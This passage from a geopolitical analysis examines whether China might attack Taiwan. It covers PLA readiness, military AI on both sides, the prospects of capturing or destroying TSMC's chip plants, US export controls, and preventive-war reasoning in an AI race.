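These problems probably make a planned invasion less likely for a few years. A leader who doubts his commanders' reports has good reason to wait, and new commanders need time to learn their jobs. But officers who have watched their predecessors disappear may be afraid to tell Xi that the PLA isn't ready, so if he did decide on war, he might do so with worse advice.

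### Have the restraints on Beijing weakened?

McKinney and Harris give one of the most alarming forecasts. In a study for the US Army War College, they argue that most of the things that once made an invasion too hard or too costly for Beijing have decayed, and that China also gains less than it used to from holding back. They identify four changes:

- The "One China" formula, which let Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement, has lost much of its force.
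- China's economy is growing more slowly, which weakens the Communist Party's claim to rule.
- The United States is cutting China out of the global chip supply chain and building chip plants of its own.
- The military balance gives China a chance of success that will later shrink.

On this basis they put the chance of a major invasion within ten years near the top of the 51 to 80 percent range. They admit that few specialists agree. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of experts thought an invasion possible in that period, but only 10 percent thought it probable.

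Their argument counts US chip policy as one of four changes that add to the danger, and the other three would remain if Washington dropped its controls. The percentage is harder to defend because it is a judgement about how several trends combine, with no comparable cases from which to calculate it. The peace since January 2024 is weak evidence for or against it. If the true chance of an invasion were 75 percent, spread evenly over the decade, there would still be about a two in three chance of no invasion in the first three years.

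Ningrong Liu, who grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, calls the 2027 countdown a mirage. He argues that a government expecting war soon would be preparing Fujian for attack instead of filling it with expensive civilian projects. The new Xiamen Xiang'an airport is three kilometres from Taiwan-controlled Kinmen, and China is also building high-speed railways, industrial parks and technology clusters along the coast. Beijing also subsidises Fujian companies that hire young Taiwanese.

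This is reasonable evidence that Beijing did not expect a war when it approved the projects, but it can't show much more, as Liu partly concedes. Armies use airports and railways too, and local officials would want the investment regardless of military plans. McKinney and Harris could also accept everything Liu reports, since they argue that little would restrain Beijing if it lost the patience he describes.

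### How the PLA wants to use AI

Chinese planners expect AI to change warfare as much as engines and computer networks did. They call this "intelligentised" warfare, in which the armed forces build AI, large-scale data analysis and advanced computing into everything they do. The Pentagon reports that the PLA is still working out the theory and experimenting with the tools.

The main concept, which appeared in PLA writings in 2021, is "multi-domain precision warfare". Satellites, aircraft, ships and radars would feed information into one network. AI would sort it and identify weak points in how American forces operate, such as a communications link that many units depend on. Commanders would then direct missiles, aircraft, ships or cyberattacks at those points before the Americans could adjust. China already has more than 500 satellites that can collect intelligence, and software that sorts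 their data faster makes them more useful for finding moving ships.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. According to Domino Theory's summary, established defence companies still dominated, but private firms and civilian research institutions were winning a growing share. The contracts were for systems that combine data from different sources, systems that help commanders make decisions, and autonomous systems. Volume rose by 16 percent in a year, which would mean about 1,320 contracts in 2023 and 1,530 in 2024 if volume refers to the number of contracts.

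The study is good evidence that the PLA's interest in AI is broad and goes beyond speeches, but it is poor evidence of military power. A contract for software doesn't show that the software works or that any unit uses it. A count of contracts also gives a small trial the same weight as a major programme, and it would miss secret purchases. The same limits apply to an American official's statement that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek appears in more than 150 PLA procurement records.

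None of these uses is specific to Taiwan, and the American armed forces are buying similar tools.

### Which weaknesses AI could fix

AI should help most where the PLA has plenty of information but uses it slowly. The Pentagon expects the PLA to have trouble assessing the damage from a first round of strikes quickly enough to order a second. Software that compares before-and-after images could speed up that assessment. AI could also help with the moving targets that worry Jones and colleagues, and with planning, where staff officers have to match thousands of troops and vehicles to ships, tides and landing sites.

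Drones could make up for some shortages of trained people. Large numbers of cheap autonomous aircraft could search for air defences or draw their fire, and unmanned boats could patrol a blockade line. Domino Theory suggests that AI planning and coordination might cut the time the PLA needs to organise an operation from days to hours. Taipei and Washington would then have less warning.

Other weaknesses are physical. AI can plan how to load a landing ship, but China would still have to build more ships to carry an army's tanks across the strait. It would also need to capture a working port or build a temporary one to keep that army supplied. AI could help the PLA hunt submarines by picking out their sound from the noise of the sea, but only if the PLA had enough ships and aircraft in the right places to listen.

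Simulations can give officers practice, but they can't reproduce the fear and confusion of war. AI might make the PLA's corruption problem worse. A planning system that relies on false maintenance records would send broken equipment into battle, and its precise-looking output might make the mistake harder to notice.

AI probably helps with a blockade or bombardment more than with an invasion, because tracking merchant ships and choosing targets are largely problems of information, while the hardest part of an invasion is moving an army over water. The Pentagon thinks the PLA's ambitions also depend on advanced chips, where China was still behind in 2024. US export controls may slow the most demanding uses of AI, such as large models that advise commanders, but simpler programs for recognising targets or steering drones can run on much weaker chips.

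### AI in Taiwan's defence

Taiwan is buying AI too, much of it from American companies. In August 2025 Anduril, a US defence company, agreed to work on AI-enabled command and control with Taiwan's main weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology. Domino Theory reports that Anduril connected its Lattice software, which combines information from many sensors and weapons, to the institute's systems in live-fire demonstrations. Anduril also delivered to Taiwan the first of its Altius drones, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. In February 2026 another American company, Shield AI, signed a contract to put its autonomous piloting software into Taiwanese drones.

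A year after the Anduril agreement, Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion, or about $7.3 billion, for unmanned systems, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, also plans to use thousands of cheap air and sea drones to deter an attack, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, writes that Taiwan is betting on drone swarms as well as chips to deter Beijing, and asks whether politics and commercial problems will hinder this.

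AI may help the defenders more than the attackers in an invasion. Troopships are large, slow and expensive, and they can land troops at only a few beaches and ports. Cheap drones that can find the ships without a human pilot would add to the losses on the crossing, which is already the PLA's hardest problem. Drones would help less against a blockade, because even if they sank some Chinese warships, they couldn't bring in the fuel that Taiwan imports.

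Much depends on whether Taiwan can build and use the drones in time, since a budget, like a PLA contract, doesn't guarantee a working weapon. Domino Theory warns that faster, AI-enabled command systems on both sides could leave little time for diplomacy in a crisis and push each side to strike before it lost its weapons. That could turn a clash into a war that neither government had planned.

### AI as a cause of the decision

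The evidence suggests that AI is one contribution to a military capability China seeks for older reasons, so the PLA's interest in AI does not make AI a reason for war. China wanted to be able to take Taiwan long before it had useful military AI, and the PLA's leaders set the 2027 goal about three years before the first broad US chip controls. When Beijing announced the goal, it included modernising through AI, alongside better weapons, organisation and training.

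AI could still affect when China acts. If Xi is waiting for his commanders to tell him they can win, AI could bring a war forward by letting them say so sooner. Better defences in Taiwan could delay it in the same way. For now, shortages of landing ships and reliable commanders look like larger obstacles than software, so AI's effect on an invasion is probably small, though it could be larger for a blockade.

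Xi will also have to act on his beliefs about the PLA's readiness, which may be wrong. The PLA relies heavily on quantitative wargames to test its plans, and the Pentagon thinks the PLA is almost certainly adding AI to them. If officers feed flattering data into those games, the AI-assisted results could lead Xi to believe the PLA is ready when it is not.

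## Would taking or destroying Taiwan's chip plants help China in AI?

Winning a war over Taiwan would not automatically give China any AI chips. TSMC's plants run on a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and expertise, and a war would cut off most of it. China might still gain on the US in AI by destroying the plants, because American companies depend on them more than Chinese companies do.

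### What a captured plant would need

TSMC makes chips by printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other essential machines come from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, argued in 2022 that China would have no substitutes if these suppliers stopped sending parts.

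Many of the machines would probably break down before an embargo had time to matter. Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist, writes in The National Interest that machines left idle for even a few days collect dust and other contaminants and need extensive cleaning. After weeks of war, he says, they would need to be taken apart and rebuilt. Unnamed experts told him that TSMC's staff might not manage this without foreign help even in peacetime. In 2021, a commission that advises the US Congress on China similarly warned, as quoted by Defense Priorities, that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes "months or years" to repair or replace.

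The plants also need steady electricity and a lot of clean water. Turton expects the PLA to attack Taiwan's power system, as Russia has attacked Ukraine's. Water is already scarce. He reports that TSMC acquired trucks that can bring in more than 150,000 tons a day during droughts, and in a war the government would want those trucks for other things. The PLA could try to spare the power lines and reservoirs that serve the plants, but that would leave much of the island's infrastructure working for the defenders too.

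Chemicals are even harder to protect because they come from abroad. Turton's examples are the Japanese companies Resonac, which supplies a compound for polishing wafers, and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Shipments would stop as soon as an invasion began, even without an embargo, because few merchant ships would sail into the fighting.

China would also need engineers to run the plants. In The Diplomat's 2020 article *Would China Invade Taiwan for TSMC?*, John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans noted that TSMC was recruiting more of its workforce abroad. Foreign citizens would be unlikely to stay in an occupied Taiwan by choice, and holding them there would add to the political damage from the war. Taiwanese engineers might flee or be in the army. Those who remained would have to do exacting work for an occupier, and even slight carelessness could ruin a batch of wafers.

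Even if China captured the plants in working order, Nvidia and Apple would presumably stop sending them chip designs. Chinese companies have their own designs, but getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years, so the plants would have few Chinese products to make at first.

Lee and Kleinhans add that TSMC stays ahead only by continually improving its processes with its suppliers. Even if a captured TSMC somehow kept running, it would therefore fall further behind each year. They conclude that the plants would be at most a "collateral benefit" of a war Beijing started for other reasons. The 2023 Council on Foreign Relations essay says more bluntly that China would be "incapable of operating" the plants.

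Jared McKinney, who also co-wrote the forecast of a probable invasion, disagrees. In Turton's summary, McKinney argues that China could get through the short-term disruption, use the captured EUV machines to develop its own industry and end up largely self-reliant in chips. Turton's points about dust and water don't fully answer this, because Chinese engineers could learn from a machine that no longer worked. But ASML has its own network of specialised suppliers, and Defense Priorities cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region dominates, mostly the United States or its allies. A captured machine might save Chinese engineers some time, but they would still lack the factories that make its parts.

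### What has changed since 2020

Lee and Kleinhans also argued that, because China's technology companies still relied on foreign suppliers in 2020, Beijing would not want to risk those supplies for an uncertain gain. This argument is weaker now that Washington has cut off many of those supplies.

The latest American restriction on Chinese chip designers' use of TSMC took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, TSMC could inspect a Chinese company's design and make the chip without a special licence if it was not too powerful. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, gives the limit as 30 billion transistors. According to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, TSMC has told its staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US export licence. It will generally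 offer those customers only its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

Investors in China's stock markets reacted as though Chinese AI chips depended partly on foreign companies. Shares in the chip designer Enflame fell by 20 percent on 19 November, and those in its rival MetaX fell by almost 15 percent. The Economic Observer explains that most "domestic chipmakers" only design chips and must hire a foundry, often a foreign one, to make them.

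These changes weaken one reason for Beijing not to attack, because China has fewer foreign suppliers left to lose. But they don't make capturing the plants more practical. If anything, China's engineers have worked less with TSMC's best processes in recent years than they would have without the controls.

### Control without a battle

The best case for capture leaves the plants untouched, which avoids most of the problems above. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) imagine Chinese "exercises" in 2027 that scare off most ships and aircraft for three months. Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments and the fuel for the plants' power stations are safe. Food runs short in Taiwan, unemployment rises and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises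 to protect the island's sea and air traffic if Taipei agrees.

Whether this would work depends on how foreign governments responded. The Council on Foreign Relations essay assumes that Washington would refuse to support plants under Chinese control. Collins and Erickson are less sure, because cutting off TSMC would also deprive its customers of chips. They point to Washington's reluctance to block Russian oil sales after the invasion of Ukraine, for fear of raising prices at home. If American and allied governments kept supplying a Chinese-owned TSMC, Beijing could decide who got the world's best chips.

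Collins and Erickson call their scenario low-probability and list several ways it could fail. American investors held 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan, and US authorities could try to invalidate a forced sale. Many of the company's executives are US citizens or have children who are. Workers might quietly damage equipment or stop taking the care the job requires.

We can also infer little about Beijing's motive from the scenario. A Taiwanese government that let Beijing control its sea and air traffic would already have given up much of its independence. Beijing would have most of what it has wanted since 1949, as well as a chip company.

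### What destruction would do to each side

Destroying the plants is much easier than capturing them. Technology analyst Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that Chinese missiles could destroy them without an invasion. A blockade could also stop the plants by cutting off fuel and chemicals, though some might recover once the blockade ended.

Existing data centres would keep running, but China and the United States would both lose supplies of new chips, and the United States has much more at stake. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Sherry Hsiao, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. Its main challenger, AMD's Helios, relies on Taiwanese companies for several stages of production, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house chip. Replacing the chip plants alone would therefore not be enough to get American AI companies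 building again.

There is also no spare capacity to replace lost production. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" for new data centres. He also said a new plant takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but he expected that money to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

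TSMC's Arizona plants have reduced the danger only slightly so far. When Thompson wrote in January, they made a small part of the company's advanced chips and still depended on Taiwan for packaging, so an attack that wrecked the packaging plants there would also have held up the Arizona chips. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the Arizona expansion will make a meaningful difference before the AI race is decided, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

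China's AI industry has less to lose if Taiwan's chip plants stop production because it has already lost most of its access to their advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a 7-nanometre process with older Western machines. In June, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a $295 billion Chinese plan for data centres that would run mostly on domestic chips. In July, *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reported that China's AI giants were buying more domestic chips under direct pressure from Beijing.

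But China still depends partly on foreign chipmakers. *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026), from the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, reports that several Chinese AI chipmakers were still using Samsung or TSMC when the November rule arrived. It forecasts that the rule will hurt the companies that build AI models, though it may help Chinese foundries and toolmakers. China can also still buy some Nvidia chips under American licences, and TSMC makes those too.

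A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how destroying the plants could help China relative to the United States. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and add 60 a year, 55 of which depend on Taiwan. Chinese companies have 20 units and add 12 a year, 4 of which depend on Taiwan.

| After three years | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants keep running | 280 | 56 | 5.0 to 1 |
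| China destroys the plants | 115 | 44 | 2.6 to 1 |
| China destroys the plants and sanctions halve its own output | 115 | 32 | 3.6 to 1 |

Destroying the plants would leave China with less compute than it would have had in peacetime. It would narrow the American lead in AI but not eliminate it. A Chinese leader would see this as a gain only if their main concern was the size of that lead, which is a motive for preventive war, rather than better AI for hospitals and factories.

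The sanctions row matters because SMIC also depends on foreign machines. Lee and Kleinhans expected an invasion to drastically reduce cooperation with both mainland foundries and a captured TSMC. The table leaves out American attacks on Chinese chip plants or data centres, which would be possible if the United States and China went to war.

A 2021 industry study, cited by Defense Priorities, estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries. The cost would probably be higher today because the AI boom has greatly increased demand, although the plants in Arizona provide a start. The United States would at least have help rebuilding, since ASML and the Japanese chemical companies would still sell to it, and Samsung and Intel already make advanced chips.

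China would have to rebuild without those suppliers. Thompson thought in early 2025 that SMIC would make little further progress until a Chinese company developed its own EUV machine, and a wartime embargo would make even SMIC's existing machines harder to maintain. The United States would most likely lose more AI capacity in the first few years, while China's losses would be smaller but last longer.

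The damage would also extend beyond AI. The industry study estimated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue, while makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion because they can't finish a phone or a car without its chips. Chinese factories make a great many of those devices.

### The silicon shield

The silicon shield depends on how much losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China, and Thompson thinks US policy has weakened it. He first made the argument in 2020, when the Trump administration barred Huawei from using TSMC, and developed it in February 2025 in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. As long as China needs TSMC's chips, he writes, it has "a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone". Each restriction pushes Chinese companies to do without TSMC, so Beijing would lose less by attacking. Meanwhile, the AI boom has made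 American companies more dependent on the island. Thompson concludes that Washington should let Chinese companies, including Huawei, buy Nvidia's best chips and have their own chips made at TSMC. It should also stop sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese foundries, so that China has to keep relying on Taiwan.

It is hard to dispute that losing access to the best AI chips left China with less to lose in a war, but the reduction was small. Defense Priorities reported in 2022 that the most advanced logic chips made up only 2 percent of the whole chip market, and the early export controls left most other chips unrestricted. China was still importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year when the Council on Foreign Relations essay appeared in 2023.

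The November rule goes further because it also affects ordinary products. The Economic Observer points out that chips at 14 and 16 nanometres have been in mass production for more than a decade and are common in phones, cars and optical networks. Some Chinese designers of these products can no longer use TSMC without an American ruling on their chip. This strengthens Thompson's argument more than a ban on AI chips alone would have. But much of the shield remains, because a Chinese designer can ask Washington to classify a chip as uncontrolled, and Chinese phone makers can buy processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company on Washington's list of approved designers.

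Another problem with Thompson's remedy is that Beijing may not want China to rely on TSMC, even if Washington offers access. He expects Huawei would use TSMC if it could, because its chips are better. But Liu's report of official pressure to buy domestic chips suggests that Beijing would resist becoming dependent again, even if doing so somewhat hurt China's AI companies.

A more basic objection, made in the Council on Foreign Relations essay, is that Beijing would accept the economic damage to keep unification possible. Defense Priorities agrees, and cites a 2016 RAND estimate that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent and the American economy by 5 to 10 percent. If Chinese leaders would accept losses on that scale to keep Taiwan from separating permanently, a chip shortage would hardly change their minds.

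This reply is less convincing when Taiwan has done nothing new and Beijing could postpone the war, because economic losses should then matter more. Even so, the AI chips China has already lost are minor compared with a fall of a quarter or more in national output. The effect Thompson describes is probably real but small.

Defense Priorities raises another possibility that is more worrying in the long run. If the fear of losing Taiwan's chips does hold China back, Beijing has good reason not to attack until it can make its own. That fear would then delay a war without preventing it, and it would weaken as Chinese foundries improved, even if Washington lifted all its export controls. American policy would affect how quickly they improved. Controls on chips give Chinese companies more reason to build a domestic industry, while controls on chipmaking machines make it harder to build one.

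### Would Xi trade Taiwan for chips?

In a thought experiment from the Global Taiwan Institute, Xi can have a secure supply of chips if he accepts Taiwan's permanent separation. It is hard to imagine him agreeing. A leader who mainly wanted the chips would, since he would get them without a war and from plants that still worked. This is a good argument against the idea that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is really a claim to TSMC. But it relies on what is already known about Xi and adds no new evidence, because no one has ever made him such an offer.

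Suppose Taiwan promised to destroy its own plants if China invaded, and its engineers planned to leave. The institute's article also doubts that this would deter Xi if he was already close to attacking. McKinney has proposed roughly this threat, reasoning that China would lose interest if it could not have the plants. The threat is much weaker if the plants are not what China wants from an invasion. Turton goes further and suggests that Beijing might welcome the loss of the plants because it would demoralise Taiwan.

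Neither case addresses when China might attack. A test of that would compare two Chinese governments with the same claim to Taiwan, the same army and the same view of Taiwanese politics, one with all the AI chips it needs and the other falling further behind the United States each year. Both would refuse to give up Taiwan in exchange for chips, but the second might still attack sooner. The Global Taiwan Institute's experiment cannot rule that out, and it was written before the first broad export controls, when few people would have thought to ask.

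### The proposal to keep Chinese designs away from TSMC

One way to test this is to look at the Chinese government's industrial policy. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of Commerce was consulting companies about new export restrictions (Reuters, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports*, 2026). One idea was to stop overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, from producing advanced chips designed by companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The ministry also asked about limits on sending training data abroad, on foreign downloads of Chinese AI models and on Western purchases of Chinese start-ups.

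The way foundries work strengthens Hsiao's point that such a ban would run counter to a plan to seize TSMC. Engineers have to adapt each chip design to a particular foundry's process, so a government that expected to own TSMC in a few years would want Chinese designers to keep working with the company and have chips ready for its production lines. If Beijing barred them, China would have very little to make in the captured plants. In July some Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, so Beijing was considering giving up something of real value.

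It is less clear what came of the idea. On 16 October the government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the restricted group includes methods for designing "2.5-dimensional" and "3-dimensional" AI chips, which place several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base or stack them. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) also describes limits on chip design technologies. Neither article mentions a ban on foreign foundries, although officials could perhaps treat sending a design to TSMC as an export. The draft was still open for public comment when Washington's November rule shut most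 of those designers out of TSMC anyway.

That makes the proposal weaker evidence against a plan to capture the plants than a firm policy would be. Several ordinary motives would also explain it. The ministry may have wanted to protect Chinese designs from copying, guarantee orders for SMIC, or prepare companies for an American cut-off that many people could foresee.

A government that planned to destroy the plants would also want its companies out of TSMC beforehand, so the proposal isn't evidence against such a plan. The Ministry of Commerce also might not know of the plan, because the people who decide on war would have little reason to tell the officials who write export lists.

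## Could fear of losing the AI race make Beijing act sooner?

If a Chinese attack wrecked Taiwan's chip plants, China would lose some compute and the United States would lose far more. Beijing would want that outcome only if it cared more about the size of the American lead than about its own supply of chips. It would also need a reason to act soon, and some analysts think the AI race could be that reason.

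### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick begin with the belief among many US policymakers that AGI will arrive within a few years. President Trump's AI adviser has said that neither country can risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage. Washington's chip controls follow from that belief. Chinese leaders may not share it, but faster progress in American labs, more controls and more alarming rhetoric could persuade them. If they came to think that the Americans were near a breakthrough and that China's own approach was too slow, they might try to hold back American AI, as Washington has tried to hold back China's.

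Taiwan is where an attacker could most easily slow American AI development, at least until TSMC's American plants can run without relying on the island, which will probably take until 2030 or later. An attack for that purpose would have to come before then.

The PLA's readiness goal is for 2027, the Party Congress late that year may be Xi's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think these events could create a volatile setting for a technological race. They may be right, but the dates would coincide without modern AI, so if a war did come in 2028, it would be very hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

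They don't predict a war, and they rank politics above AI throughout. They also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the PLA. They claim only that AI could add to Beijing's existing reasons to consider an attack, because the same operation might both bring Taiwan under its rule and level the AI race.

China's effort to reduce its dependence on foreign chipmaking complicates the argument about timing. Domino Theory reports that Huawei is aiming for 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. An attack would hurt China less after that date, and would hurt the United States less after about 2030. A Chinese government that planned its war around chips would therefore have a reason to wait a few years, but also a reason to attack before about 2030.

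### The feedback loop

The early-2026 article in Domino Theory argues more broadly that AI competition and military tension around Taiwan intensify each other. Washington restricts China's access to chips to protect its lead. China responds by building its own chip industry and rehearsing operations against Taiwan. That makes American dependence on the island look dangerous, so Washington presses TSMC to move production to the United States. Taiwan then becomes less indispensable to the United States, which could tempt Beijing to test whether the Americans would still defend it. Each government thinks its own moves are defensive and the other's are offensive.

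The article's strongest evidence is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. In its forecast, five American companies would spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while four Chinese competitors planned to spend about $70 billion the following year. By its estimate, China produced the equivalent of 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips in 2025, while the United States produced about 4 million, 25 times as many. If computing power determines who has the best AI, and AI increasingly determines who has the strongest armed forces, China's "window to act may be narrowing". According to the article, Beijing might exploit Taiwan's place in the supply chain while that still gives it power over the Americans, though it probably wouldn't capture working plants.

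This loop is weakest at the step from chip policy to military pressure. The PLA's exercises and flights have not coincided with US chip decisions, and flights fell by about half in 2026 while China remained far behind in compute. The article itself attributes the exercises to "familiar irritants" such as arms sales and Taiwan's politics. Without that step, the argument still describes a real economic rivalry but doesn't explain why it would become military.

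One incident fits the argument better. In autumn 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Chinese Embassy posted on X that China's Jilin-1 satellites could observe the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight plants. Domino Theory interprets this as a warning about what could happen if the export controls continued. That is possible, since AI chips had been on the summit's agenda. But the post was aimed at "separatist forces", Beijing's standard complaint, and Hsinchu is an obvious place to mention if the aim is to frighten Taiwan. If Beijing wanted to bargain over export controls, it would need to make the threat much clearer.

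### How preventive war works

Both arguments are about preventive war. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses the idea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A state that starts such a war is worried about its position later, so the enemy need not be about to attack. (If it were, striking first would be pre-emptive.)

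Both governments would usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Washington could promise never to use advanced AI against China's vital interests, and Beijing could leave Taiwan alone in return. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why Beijing might not believe the promise. A penalty that would deter Washington from breaking it today, such as damage to its reputation, might seem trivial to a much more powerful United States later. American intentions could also change with the next president, or with the temptations of having so much power. Beijing might therefore fight even if it understood current American intentions perfectly, because it could not rely on them to last.

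The decision can be written as a rough sum. Let L be the loss that Beijing expects from falling behind in AI, p the chance that attacking Taiwan would prevent that loss, and C the expected cost of the war. AI alone would justify an attack if p × L were greater than C. But Beijing also wants Taiwan for older reasons. If U is what it expects to gain from taking the island now instead of waiting, it would attack when

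U + (p × L) > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would do Beijing 100 units of harm, falling behind in AI would do 40, and an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing Beijing from falling behind. AI then adds 20 to the case for attacking, far too little to justify a war by itself. If U, the value of Beijing's other reasons to attack, is 50, the total is 70 and Beijing waits. If U is 85, the total is 105 and Beijing attacks, although it would not have done so without AI. So Powers-Riggs and Bresnick can consistently say that politics matters most and that AI might still change the outcome. AI could change it only if the decision was already close without it.

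Mueller mentions that Japan began a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would feel similarly desperate. Japan, like China today, was under American trade restrictions, but those cut off most of the oil its navy needed to fight for long. China's navy and air force can operate without Nvidia's best chips, so the chip controls put Beijing under much less pressure to decide quickly.

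For the AI race to bring on a war in this way, Chinese leaders would have to believe five things at once:

- AI will decide the balance of power between China and the United States.
- China will fall behind and stay behind.
- Attacking Taiwan would prevent this.
- No cheaper remedy exists.
- The gain, including whatever else Beijing gets from taking Taiwan, outweighs the risk of war with the United States.

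The danger is small because all five conditions must hold, but it is also sensitive to changes in belief. If each condition had a 30 percent chance of holding, given that the ones above it did, the chance of all five would be about 0.24 percent. If a dramatic American breakthrough raised the first two to 90 percent each, the chance of all five would be about 2.2 percent, which is still low but nine times higher. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones.

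### How likely do researchers think it is?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) assesses the general danger that AGI would lead to preventive war. Its framework, as quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect (including how large and lasting it will be), how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. Conflict counts as inevitable if the rival would make extreme demands once it was stronger, even if it would not invade.

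They applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The United States currently looks more likely than China to have such a monopoly, so this second finding suggests a lower risk of attack by Beijing than by Washington.

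*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusions. In the passages Clark quotes, the risk of preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they thought that a rival would soon have them at its mercy and that they could strike without starting a general war. If AI spread slowly through economies and armies, countries that were behind would have time to catch up and less reason to fight.

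*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes one of the more alarmed views. It argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI far more than China's, and could even give China "a decisive advantage in AI capabilities". That argument is little evidence of whether Chinese leaders see the matter that way. The paper also says that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 10 percent or more, but that estimate covers invasions for any reason.

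*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from two assumptions. The first, which Americans who want to race usually make, is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states put their own survival first. If both are true, a race should make war between great powers more likely, because the losing side could attack to stop its rival from gaining that advantage. This is a good argument against people who hold both assumptions, but it does not apply to Chinese leaders who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

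Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give that doubt as one of several reasons for caution in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Politicians who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think China or the United States might take a similar risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

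Most of this research is about attacks on a rival's own AI programme, and Taiwan is a somewhat different target. Its chip plants are outside the United States, it has no nuclear weapons, and Beijing already claims the island. Chinese leaders might therefore be more tempted to attack Taiwan than to strike data centres in Texas. But an attack on Taiwan would not affect the chips that American companies already have.

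### Would losing the race leave China defenceless?

If Chinese leaders believed that a country with AGI could disarm its rivals and dictate to them, they might think almost any risk was worth taking to avoid losing the race. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection that this belief would be wrong.

China can destroy American cities without first defeating the American armed forces. To escape that threat, Washington would have to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AGI could make either possible. To disarm China, the United States would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, using thousands of pieces of equipment never tested together in a real war. China could add decoys, disconnect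 its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons where missile defences could not stop them. He thinks an AGI would struggle even to calculate the odds of success.

A much larger economy would not solve the problem either. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side shows how much risk it will accept, so the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker.

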